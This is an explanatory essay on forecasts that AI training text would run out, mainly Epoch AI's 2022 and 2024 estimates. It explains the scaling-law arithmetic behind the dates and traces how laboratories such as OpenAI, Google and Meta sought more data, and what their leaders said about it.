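# How forecasts of training data exhaustion affected AI laboratories, and what became of the forecasts

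## Why larger language models need more text

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of writing, most of it from the public web. Each generation of models has needed more text than the last, but the supply of human writing is limited. The research institute Epoch AI published *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. An update (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the likely year to 2028. Meanwhile, AI laboratories bought archives, scanned books, trained models on the output of other models and shifted much of their effort to other kinds of training.

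Did the forecasts cause any of this, or did they describe a shortage that the laboratories already knew about? Did the laboratories' responses make the forecasts wrong? If publishing a forecast can prompt responses that make it wrong, how useful are forecasts of AI capabilities?

### Tokens, pretraining and loss

Before a model can process text, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Each token comes from a fixed list and is often a short word, sometimes a fragment of a longer one. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a report on models the company released for anyone to download, describes a tokenizer with a list of 201,088 entries. In English, a token averages about 0.8 of a word, so a trillion tokens is roughly 800 billion words, or eight million books of 100,000 words each.

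Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. At each point in a document, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then shifts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. This repeats trillions of times. Because the text itself contains the right answers, nobody has to label anything, and almost any human writing can be used. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes the process as training a compressor on a very large corpus. This is equivalent to training a predictor, because the better a program predicts a text, the less of it one needs to store. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that most other techniques in AI only harness the intelligence that arises during pretraining. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward on tasks, comes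 afterwards.

Researchers track pretraining by its loss, also known as log-perplexity, which is the average penalty per token for the model's predictions on text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate" coming next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, which is 0.69 at 50 percent, 4.6 at 1 percent and zero at 100 percent.

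Small differences in loss matter a good deal. By Pachocki's figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a held-out sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical probability assigned to the correct token rose only from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the later model.

### Why model size and text grow together

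Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of text and in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a training run uses. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A developer with a fixed compute budget must therefore choose between training a large model on little text and training a smaller one on more.

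The reason not to go to either extreme shows in a formula from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the Google DeepMind paper on which nearly all later estimates of the demand for text rest:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in training, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fitted to their experiments. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because no predictor can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term with N is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss due to the limited amount of training text. If the model grows but the amount of text does not, only the term with N shrinks. The term with D stays the same and soon makes up most of the loss that could still be removed.

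Compute ties the two together. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: a multiplication and an addition when the model makes its prediction, and about twice that work when the procedure calculates the correction. So

C = 6ND

Because C depends on the product of parameters and text, increasing either by one percent takes the same amount of additional compute. The best split is the point at which either increase would lower the loss by the same amount. At any other split, a developer could get a better model with the same compute by using more parameters and less text, or the reverse.

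Researchers disagreed about how to divide extra compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of it into size, so that a tenfold budget would go to a model 5.5 times as large trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers built accordingly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet both trained on 300 billion tokens. MT-NLG had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. If the advice had been right, developers would have had little reason to worry about running out of text soon.

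Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and came to a different answer. In one of their three methods, they trained models of various sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. At each budget, the final loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the lowest point marked the best size. Both the best size and the best amount of text grew very nearly with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the text. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the corrections to a model's parameters shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every model, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Most of their models were also much smaller.

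DeepMind then tested the result by training a full-size model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

The result has held up better than some of the statistics behind it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, reconstructed the data and found that the published fit of the three-part formula describes them poorly. But the fit was only one of three methods, and the other two give equal growth of size and text without it. A more serious limit is that Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs, Gopher and Chinchilla. They warned of significant uncertainty in extrapolating over many orders of magnitude, as a forecast of the demand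 for text must.

### From compute to tokens

Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens for 70 billion parameters is 20 tokens per parameter, and that ratio became the rule of thumb for compute-optimal training:

D = 20N

Put N = D/20 into C = 6ND, and C = 6D²/20. Solved for the text, this gives

D = √(20C/6)

Epoch AI used this equation to turn projections of compute into projections of text. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP each. Multiplying that by 20 and dividing by six gives 1.67 × 10²⁶, and the square root is 1.29 × 10¹³, or about 13 trillion tokens. Neither OpenAI nor Google disclosed how many tokens it used, but Villalobos and colleagues could compare the estimate with disclosed figures for other models. DBRX, from the company Databricks, was trained on a reported 12 trillion tokens, and Meta's Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

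By the same steps, a run a thousand times larger, at 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, needs 4.08 × 10¹⁴ tokens. That is about 400 trillion tokens, or more than 300 trillion words. The amount of text grows by a factor of only about 32, the square root of a thousand. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Those typists would need more than four years to write enough for one such run.

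Few developers stick to 20 tokens per parameter, however. The ratio gives the best model for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Each token a model generates takes compute in proportion to the model's size, so a developer who expects heavy use will prefer a smaller model trained on more text, even if it is slightly worse for the same training compute. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) calls such models inference-optimal, where inference means running a finished model, but the practice is more commonly called overtraining.

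If a developer overtrains by a factor k, the ratio becomes 20k tokens per parameter, and the same algebra gives D = √(20kC/6). With compute C fixed, the model trains on √k times as much text and has 1/√k times as many parameters. The formula also covers undertraining, where k is below one.

| Compute (FLOP) | Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 (undertrained, k = ¼) | 1.3 trillion | 6.5 trillion |
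| 5 × 10²⁵ | 20 (compute-optimal) | 650 billion | 13 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁵ | 100 (overtrained, k = 5) | 290 billion | 29 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 5 (undertrained, k = ¼) | 41 trillion | 200 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 20 (compute-optimal) | 20 trillion | 410 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | 100 (overtrained, k = 5) | 9 trillion | 910 trillion |

Real models have departed far from the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, in both directions. Gopher, at about one token per parameter, was undertrained nearly twentyfold. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was overtrained about tenfold, and the 8-billion-parameter version, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens, nearly a hundredfold. Frontier models tend to be overtrained less, since overtraining a very large model is expensive. Villalobos and colleagues took fivefold as a reasonable guess for them, though their simple model of revenues and costs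 could justify up to a hundredfold. For a fixed supply of text, the size of the largest possible training run is inversely proportional to the overtraining factor, k. Text enough for a compute-optimal run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is enough for only 10²⁸ at fivefold overtraining.

A laboratory that has used all the text it can find can still reduce the loss for a while by enlarging the model, which is called undertraining. This shrinks the model-size term, the middle term of the loss formula. In the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues, that term makes up about 46 percent of the loss above the floor at the best split of compute between model size and text, so even an infinitely large model could remove no more than that. Using the same scaling laws, Villalobos and colleagues estimated that undertraining on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could yield gains equivalent to about two more orders of magnitude of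 compute-optimal scaling before the gains levelled off.

### What "running out" can mean

The phrase covers three different claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The narrowest is that the largest training run uses all the public text there is. Epoch AI forecasts this event by comparing the size of the largest training set with the effective stock, which is the amount of public human text after removing low-quality material and counting useful repeated passes over the rest. The 300 trillion tokens above are Epoch AI's estimate of that stock. Laboratories could still train a better model the year after reaching it, as the arithmetic of undertraining shows.

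The loss formula does not support a different claim, that more text no longer helps, because each doubling of the text cuts the last term by the same fraction, so the gains shrink but never end. Text of poor quality could still fail to help, and Hoffmann and colleagues suggested, as speculation, that larger datasets help only when the data is good. A stalled loss doesn't prove that text has stopped helping either. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. It then began to fall fast. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, put the decline at about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year since. OpenAI's chart shows dates but not the compute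 behind each model, an omission that Raschka regrets, or anything about the text, so it doesn't show whether the flat years came from a lack of text, a lack of compute or a decision to spend the effort elsewhere. The held-out sample is also small, and the company changed tokenizers along the way, which may have distorted the comparison.

The broadest claim is that AI progress stops, and those same flat years are evidence against it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later o3, which reasons at length before answering. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not measure that kind of gain because it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan (2026) points out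 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (This is the Kaplan of the 2020 scaling laws, now chief science officer at Anthropic.) A laboratory could therefore use up the public text, see its loss flatten and still release a much stronger model.

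## How the exhaustion dates were calculated

An early version of the argument appeared in July 2022, four months after DeepMind published the Chinchilla result, in a blog post titled "chinchilla's wild implications" by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. If a model needs 20 tokens of training text per parameter, making it bigger is of limited use without more text. nostalgebraist estimated the stock of high-quality text and concluded that it could support a compute-optimal model at most 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla, or about 112 billion parameters trained on some 2.2 trillion tokens. GPT-3 and Gopher already had more parameters, though they had trained on far less text.

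The post gave a limit on the size of models but not the year developers would reach it. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) cited the post and estimated that year in *Will we run out of ML data?*, the summary of Epoch AI's first paper. They calculated when the size of the largest training set, which grows fast, would catch up with the stock of text, which grows slowly.

### The 2022 stock: nine trillion words

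Nobody had a direct measure of text quality, so Villalobos and colleagues looked at what developers chose to train on in three well-documented collections: The Pile, DeepMind's MassiveText and the training set of Google's PaLM model. About half of each was web text, much of it filtered by some sign of approval, such as upvotes on Reddit. Books made up 15 to 20 percent, scientific papers 10 to 20 percent, and code and news less than 10 percent each. In all these sources somebody had already judged the text, whether peer reviewers, Wikipedia editors or readers who vote, and this became the working definition of high quality.

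"Will we run out of data?" estimated the stock of high-quality text from the sources that could be counted. Up to 170 million scientific papers in English, at about 6,000 words each, come to as much as a trillion words. Digitized books contained between 620 billion and 1.8 trillion words, and public code on GitHub between 320 billion and 4.2 trillion. The paper assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30 to 50 percent of a high-quality dataset, and so scaled the total up to 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. Nine trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens, which Epoch AI later rounded to 10 trillion.

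The last step is the weak one because Villalobos and colleagues did not count the good web text, which made up half or more of the mixture, but inferred its amount from the mixture's proportions. In their model, a limited supply of books and papers therefore also limited how much web text a developer could use, even though web text in general was plentiful. Their central estimate for all text, regardless of quality, was 740 trillion words, about 80 times the high-quality figure, with a range from 69 trillion to 71 quadrillion. They thought a single rich company such as Google could probably get 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together a quadrillion, while ten quadrillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's phone calls, text messages and video meetings. A forecast built on these numbers depends very heavily on how good text is distinguished from bad.

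### The first dates

Neither stock grows quickly. Villalobos and colleagues assumed the supply of the best text would grow with the world economy, at 4 to 5 percent a year, because professionals write much of it. For ordinary web text, they multiplied the human population by the share of people online and by a constant amount of writing per person, which gave growth of about 7 percent a year, falling to 1 percent by 2100 as population growth slows and internet access levels off. They checked this model against monthly posts on Reddit, and it fitted recent years better than a plain exponential or S-curve did.

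Demand for training data grows much faster than supply. In *Trends in training dataset sizes*, Villalobos and Ho (2022) collected more than 200 notable AI models, 79 of them language models, and found that language datasets were growing by 0.22 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 1.7 (10^0.22). The largest dataset they found, used for Google's FLAN model, had 1.87 trillion words.

Epoch AI did not want to rely on that trend alone, because an abnormally large increase in compute had driven it. So the team made another projection from the Chinchilla result. They forecast how much compute the largest training run would use in each future year, and took the compute-optimal amount of text to grow with its square root. Crossing each projection with each stock gave these median dates, with 90 percent intervals:

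| Stock | Dataset trend continues | Datasets follow compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

A simple calculation comes close to the first of these medians. The stock was 9/1.87, or 4.8 times, the size of the largest dataset, and log₁₀(4.8) is 0.68. At 0.22 orders of magnitude a year, growth would cover that gap in 3.1 years. Counting from FLAN's release in September 2021 gives a date in late 2024. Counting from the paper's publication in November 2022 would move it to the end of 2025, so a forecast this short depends heavily on its starting date.

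The same paper's abstract gives the date for high-quality text as "likely before 2026". Both dates come from one forecast. The median is the point by which exhaustion is as likely as not, and "before 2026" matches the late end of the intervals, both of which close in 2025. Elsewhere, the paper gives a looser range of 2023 to 2027. Journalists picked up different versions. O'Brien (2024), in *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, for the Associated Press, described the earlier forecast as a 2026 cutoff. Palazzolo, in *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, had come across the early version in Stanford's AI Index Report, as a forecast that high-quality text would probably run out within the year. Epoch AI later summarized its prediction as 2024. The 2024 revision therefore looked like a two-year delay to anyone who remembered "2026", but it was a four-year delay by Epoch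 AI's own account.

The forecasters thought a crisis was less likely than their exhaustion dates suggest. In the summary of their 2022 work, Villalobos and colleagues wrote that all their conclusions rested on "unrealistic assumptions", namely that trends in the use and production of data would continue and that nobody would make major innovations in data efficiency. They also asked members of their own team how likely it was that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040, and the average answer was about 20 percent. This is the closest the 2022 work comes to a forecast that doesn't depend on those assumptions. The exhaustion dates estimate only when two extrapolated lines would meet.

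### Counting the web in 2024

For the revision, Villalobos and colleagues replaced the recipe with an estimate of the size of the web itself. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2024 as a position paper, though it consists mostly of estimates.

Villalobos and colleagues first estimated the number of pages in Google's index, which Google does not publish. They used a word-frequency method from a 2016 study by van den Bosch and colleagues. If a word appears on one page in 10,000 in a large sample of the web, and Google reports 25 million results for it, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Villalobos and colleagues did this with 100 words, from common to rare, and combined the answers. The median was 250 billion pages, with a 95 percent interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

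The count may be inaccurate for two reasons. For the same words, Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as the programming interface Epoch AI used. The sample may also contain too much English. About 45 percent of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, are in English, while one observatory of online languages estimates the true share at about 20 percent. Correcting for this would multiply the count by at most 2.25, which Epoch AI judged too little to change its conclusions.

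The next step converted pages to tokens by multiplying the number of pages by the average bytes of text per page and the number of tokens per byte, which gave 510 trillion tokens. That implies roughly 2,000 tokens for a typical page, or 8,000 to 9,000 bytes, since a token of English web text averages a little over four characters. Tokenizers differ, and code or Chinese poetry takes more tokens for the same number of characters. But the ratio stayed between two and five characters per token across the datasets Epoch AI tested, so this step cannot change the total by much.

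Most of the 510 trillion tokens are not worth training on, so the team applied a quality filter. It then increased the estimate by counting useful repeated passes over the same data as extra tokens. The result was an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that repeated passes over the same text increase the effective stock two to five times. For 510 trillion raw tokens to yield an effective stock of 300 trillion, the filter must therefore keep between 12 and 29 percent of the raw text. The effective stock contains perhaps 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, and the rest comes from counting repeated passes over it.

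Villalobos and colleagues estimated the amount of private text but left it out of the count. They calculated that Facebook's three billion users, each writing about one post and five comments a month, had produced some 100 trillion tokens in ten years. They made similar estimates for Instagram, Twitter and Reddit, divided each platform's total by its share of web traffic to estimate the size of the whole unindexed web, and averaged the results to get 760 trillion tokens. The estimates ranged from 140 trillion to 3,000 trillion depending on the platform, so the average is accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Instant messages added about 1,000 trillion more. They doubted that any laboratory could use much of this text, because training on private messages would gravely violate privacy, the writing is probably worse than web text, and competing companies each hold a part of it.

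### From the stock to 2028

The revision again projected demand in two ways. The historical trend now had datasets growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.4 times, much faster than the 0.22 estimated in 2022. The compute-based projection assumed that developers would follow the Chinchilla ratio. Epoch AI then combined the two into a single probability distribution. The median year in which the largest training set would equal the effective stock was 2028, and there was an 80 percent chance that this would happen between 2026 and 2032.

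Most of this fits on the back of an envelope. In early 2024, the largest known datasets held a little over 10 trillion tokens. The stock was 300 trillion, and if it grew by 7 percent a year, as in the 2022 model, it would be close to 400 trillion four years later. The time needed to get from 10 to 400 is

log₁₀(400/10) / 0.38 = 1.60 / 0.38 ≈ 4.2 years

and 4.2 years from the start of 2024 is early 2028. The compute-based route ends up in the same place. A compute-optimal run on 400 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The list of models that Epoch AI maintains puts GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the outside estimate given earlier, so the increase is about 2,400-fold. With compute growing fourfold a year, the rate that O'Brien reported from the Epoch AI study, that takes about 5.6 years and ends in late 2028.

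Because the formula takes the logarithm of the stock, large errors in the stock change the date only slightly. If the true stock were ten times as large, the numerator would rise by exactly one, and the date would move by 1/0.38, or 2.6 years. This limits the effect of the weakest numbers in the paper, the count of web pages and the share of good text, which both feed into the stock. It also means that finding more text would not delay exhaustion for long. Villalobos said in Jones (2024), a *Nature* feature titled *The AI revolution is running out of data*, that a tenfold larger stock would allow only about three more years of scaling. He estimated that private text, if a single developer could get all of it, would delay the bottleneck by a year and a half.

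The growth rate matters more, because everything else is divided by it, and Epoch AI has published quite different growth rates. Its trends page puts the growth of language datasets at 3.7 times a year, or 0.57 orders of magnitude. That figure draws on models going back to 2010, including some trained on a few thousand words, so it may overstate how fast the largest datasets grow. The table applies the hand formula to the three published growth rates, starting from 10 trillion tokens in early 2024. Its rows are the low end of the interval for the stock, the 400 trillion used above, and the high end.

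| Effective stock (tokens) | Growth of 0.22 a year | Growth of 0.38 a year | Growth of 0.57 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion | 2028 | 2026 | 2025 |
| 400 trillion | 2031 | 2028 | 2026 |
| 1,000 trillion | 2033 | 2029 | 2027 |

In the middle column, varying the stock across its whole 90 percent interval moves the date only from 2026 to 2029. In the middle row, varying the growth rate moves it from 2031 to 2026. The published interval ends in 2032, so it is wider than uncertainty about the stock alone would produce.

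The growth of the stock barely affects the result of the hand calculation, which would give 3.9 years instead of 4.2 if the stock did not grow at all. Epoch AI was puzzled to find that Google's index had not grown in any consistent way over the past decade, although the number of internet users and the size of Wikipedia had. It offered several explanations. Between 2 and 16 percent of web links stop working each year, so old pages may be vanishing as fast as new ones appear. Google may hold the index to a fixed size to limit costs. Or the estimates may miss growth outside the West, where most new internet users live.

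If training sets grow 2.4 times a year, they go from using half the stock of text to using all of it in less than ten months. Text would look fairly abundant until shortly before the limit, so a laboratory that waited for signs of scarcity in its own training runs would have little time to respond.

### Overtraining brings the date forward

Half of the projection behind the 2028 date assumes compute-optimal training, and developers were already departing from that. To see how far they might go, Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer dividing a fixed compute budget between training a model and running it for customers. Customers use the model more if it is better and less if it costs more. The most profitable plan ranged from the ordinary Chinchilla ratio to overtraining by about a hundredfold, depending on how strongly customers respond to quality and price. The analysis leaves out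 the cost of gathering text, which would presumably rise as text became scarce and discourage extreme overtraining.

The stock runs out in 2027 with fivefold overtraining and in 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. Overtraining by a factor of k multiplies the text used by √k, which is 2.2 for fivefold and 10 for hundredfold. If compute grows fourfold each year, the text needed doubles each year, so these factors bring the date forward by about 1.2 and 3.3 years. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 was overtrained tenfold, and a laboratory that followed it would bring the date forward by about 1.7 years, to 2026.

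Half of the uncertainty about the date comes from uncertainty about business decisions. A laboratory's choice between a large model and a cheap one changes the projected year by about as much as a tenfold error in the estimated amount of human writing.

### Why 2024 became 2028

Epoch AI attributed the new date to two findings about training, not to people having written more. First, Penedo and colleagues showed in 2023 that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than curated collections of books and papers. The 2022 estimate had assumed that good web text comes only in fixed proportion to books, papers and code. Without that assumption, Villalobos and colleagues raised their estimate of the high-quality stock about fivefold, from 10 trillion tokens to about 50 trillion. Second, experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, also from 2023, showed that models could train on the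 same text several times without significant harm, which added the further factor of two to five.

These factors multiply to 100 to 250 trillion tokens, a little short of the published 300 trillion, so they are evidently rounded. At the growth rate Epoch AI used in 2022, the thirtyfold increase in the stock would have delayed exhaustion by 6.7 years, from 2024 to 2031. But the measured growth of datasets had since risen from 0.22 to 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, so the same increase delayed it by only 3.9 years, to 2028.

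Villalobos and colleagues had anticipated this kind of change in 2022. Their paper's stated limitations included the possibility that someone would find better ways to extract good text from poor sources, for instance with automatic measures of quality. They left this out of the model because they could not quantify it. The 2024 version includes the filtering and rereading methods that existed by then, but it also makes no allowance for future methods.

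Epoch AI's later analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, widened the stock again. With images, audio and video included, it puts the training data available by 2030 at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom, but at a growth rate of 0.38 orders of magnitude a year, the difference is only about four and a half years.

### What the forecasters expected to happen next

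The authors expected AI progress to continue after 2028. They named three ways around the shortage: synthetic data, learning from other kinds of data such as images and video, and techniques that get more out of each token. They argued that laboratories would put far more money into all three as text became scarce relative to compute, and wrote that "we expect such efforts to succeed". They observed that the leading laboratories had spent far more on compute than on data, and expected that to reverse if data became the bottleneck.

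The paper's evidence for this optimism is weaker than its evidence for the date. Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that better training methods were cutting the compute needed for a given performance by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, and suggested that data efficiency might improve fast enough to make up for the missing text. But they did not know how much of the improvement came from using less text. Synthetic data had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. They had little hope for more careful selection of training text because published experiments had shown modest gains. They described their arguments about alternative sources as mostly qualitative.

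"Will We Run Out of Data?" also considers undertraining as a fallback, in which models keep growing but are trained on the same 300 trillion tokens. It estimates that this would sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for another three to six years, which puts the plateau in the early 2030s even if no other way around the data limit works.

Before the revision, Epoch AI's staff had already reached an informal consensus that data would probably be a small obstacle to scaling compared with compute, because generated text and better data efficiency would make up the difference. They admitted that this rested more on intuition than on rigorous research. But on the day the 2024 study came out, Tamay Besiroglu, one of its authors, told O'Brien, "There is a serious bottleneck here," and said that a laboratory short of data could no longer scale up its models efficiently. Six months later, Villalobos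 told *Nature* that he did not think anyone at the large AI companies was panicking, or at least that they did not e-mail him if they were.

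## What the laboratories already knew, and how the forecasts spread

In November 2022, Epoch AI published its first forecasts of when training data would run out, and over the next few years laboratories did roughly what the forecasters had expected a shortage to make them do. This sequence could suggest that the forecasts influenced the laboratories, but Villalobos's remark that nobody at the large companies was e-mailing him suggests that they had little effect.

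The forecasts and the laboratories' strategy could be related in three ways. People at the laboratories may have read the forecasts and changed their plans (the direct route). The forecasts may instead have influenced investors, data sellers, publishers or governments, who then changed what the laboratories could get and at what price (the indirect route). Or forecasters and laboratories may both have drawn on the same research into scaling, especially DeepMind's Chinchilla result of March 2022, in which case the forecasts and the strategy have a common cause and neither produced the other.

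Each explanation should leave different evidence. If laboratories acted on the forecasts, their search for more text should begin after November 2022, and some internal or public document should mention the predicted dates. If the forecasts affected laboratories through other people, those people should cite them when they negotiate, invest or make policy. If a common cause led to both the forecasts and the search, the search should begin when laboratories learned how much text they needed, whether or not anyone had published a date.

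| Date | Laboratories and their leaders | Forecasters, press and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish scaling laws for language models | |
| Late 2021 | OpenAI runs short of reputable English text | |
| March 2022 | DeepMind publishes the Chinchilla result | |
| July 2022 | | nostalgebraist estimates the largest model that the stock of text can support |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Epoch AI publishes its first exhaustion dates |
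| May 2023 | Altman says that relying on internet text alone is not OpenAI's plan | |
| August 2023 | Amodei guesses that data will not block progress | |
| December 2023 | OpenAI tells the House of Lords that it needs copyrighted material | The New York Times sues OpenAI |
| April 2024 | | The New York Times reports the 2021 shortage |
| June 2024 | | Epoch AI moves its median date to 2028 |
| November 2024 | Amodei bets against a data shortage | |
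| December 2024 | Sutskever speaks of "peak data" | |
| January 2025 | Musk says that human data for training has run out | |
| June 2026 | | China announces a plan for national training datasets by 2028 |
| October 2026 | | An official Chinese newspaper repeats Epoch AI's range of 2026 to 2032 |

### The shortage of 2021

In April 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had run short of training text before anyone had published a forecast. Confino (2024), summarizing the article for Fortune, writes that the Times relied on numerous background sources and puts the shortage around 2021. DailyAI's summary dates it to late 2021 and specifies that OpenAI lacked reputable text in English. OpenAI researchers built a speech recognition tool and used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube video, after some discussion of whether YouTube's rules allowed this. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's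 president, took part.

Late 2021 was about a year before Epoch AI's first paper and at least six months before nostalgebraist's blog post, so no published forecast could have caused that search.

OpenAI was nowhere near using up the world's writing at the time. GPT-3's training text was less than 3 percent of Epoch AI's first estimate of the high-quality stock. Even the videos added little, since a million hours of speech at 150 words a minute is about nine billion words, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's training text. The company was short of good English text that it could easily get, and senior staff thought a modest amount more was worth a legal risk.

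The date is a problem for the common cause too, at least in its simplest form, because late 2021 also comes before the 2022 Chinchilla paper. The published advice was still that of Kaplan and colleagues, which called for little additional text. OpenAI's interest in text therefore didn't depend on the Chinchilla result. Its staff may have found out for themselves that more text helped, or they may just have wanted more good text than they had.

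The laboratories' awareness that data could run short may go back to the first scaling laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that these laws persuaded him in 2019 that human-level AI might come much sooner than most people thought (Henshall, 2024, *When Might AI Outsmart Us?*, TIME). Anyone who believed in scaling also knew that it required text. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, worked on that early research and later compared model size, training time and data to the reagents in a chemical reaction. If you add more of only one, the others run out and the reaction stops.

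Epoch AI took its formula for the demand for text from the Chinchilla experiments at Google's DeepMind, so Google knew at least as early as Epoch AI did how much text a large model could use. According to the Times, Google had also transcribed YouTube videos for training, and when its employees learned that OpenAI was doing so, the company kept quiet for fear of drawing attention to its own practice. A Google spokesperson told Confino that the company had only "seen unconfirmed reports" about OpenAI, and that Google trained on some YouTube content under contracts with individual creators.

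The forecasts could have played a part at Meta, whose search for data seems to have come later. Executives held a series of meetings about data after realizing that their AI products were less advanced than OpenAI's. They considered paying $10 a book for the rights to new titles and buying the publisher Simon & Schuster. They acknowledged that Meta had already used copyrighted work without permission, and decided to continue despite the risk of lawsuits. The meetings presumably took place after the release of ChatGPT, and so after Epoch AI's first paper. But Confino attributes them to OpenAI's lead and does not mention an exhaustion date.

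Epoch AI's paper and ChatGPT both appeared in November 2022. The most obvious test of the direct route, comparing what laboratories did before and after the forecast, is therefore unreliable. Any later change will mostly reflect the success of ChatGPT, which gave every competitor a reason to gather data quickly.

### What the leaders said

Several laboratory heads have talked publicly about running out of text. None of them cites Epoch AI or any other forecaster in the statements below.

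The closest thing to a trace of the forecasts is a question that Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Altman at an investment conference in May 2023. According to AssemblyAI's transcript, Collison said "some people" had argued that models were already training on roughly all of the internet's tokens, and that the number of tokens could not grow another hundredfold. Altman agreed that the naive plan of scaling up on internet text would run out, "but that's not the plan". He thought things would be all right once models passed the "synthetic data event horizon", the point at which they were smart enough to write good training data. He added that OpenAI would certainly need new techniques.

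Collison may have had Epoch AI's paper in mind, which was then six months old, but the numbers don't match. Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that the largest dataset could grow about fivefold on high-quality text alone and about 400-fold if quality did not matter, and neither is two orders of magnitude. nostalgebraist had also made a version of the argument in the summer of 2022. Altman's answer suggests that OpenAI had already dealt with the question internally. If another plan was in place by May 2023, it probably predated the forecast, because large training runs take a long time to prepare.

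A year later, he sounded less sure of synthetic data. He told a United Nations event that OpenAI had generated lots of it in experiments, O'Brien reported, but that there would be "something very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in.

In August 2023, in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what might explain a plateau below human-level intelligence. The first practical obstacle Amodei named was a lack of data. Looked at "very naively", he said, "we're not that far from running out". He still guessed that this would not block progress, because there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, but added that maybe it would be better if it did. When Patel asked whether he meant images and video, Amodei would not go into detail.

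Amodei, who later directed a laboratory's strategy, also recalled that when he saw GPT-3 in 2020, he wondered whether it would be more efficient to keep scaling up or to start adding other objectives, such as reinforcement learning. He was therefore considering an alternative to more text two years before the first forecast, for reasons of efficiency rather than scarcity.

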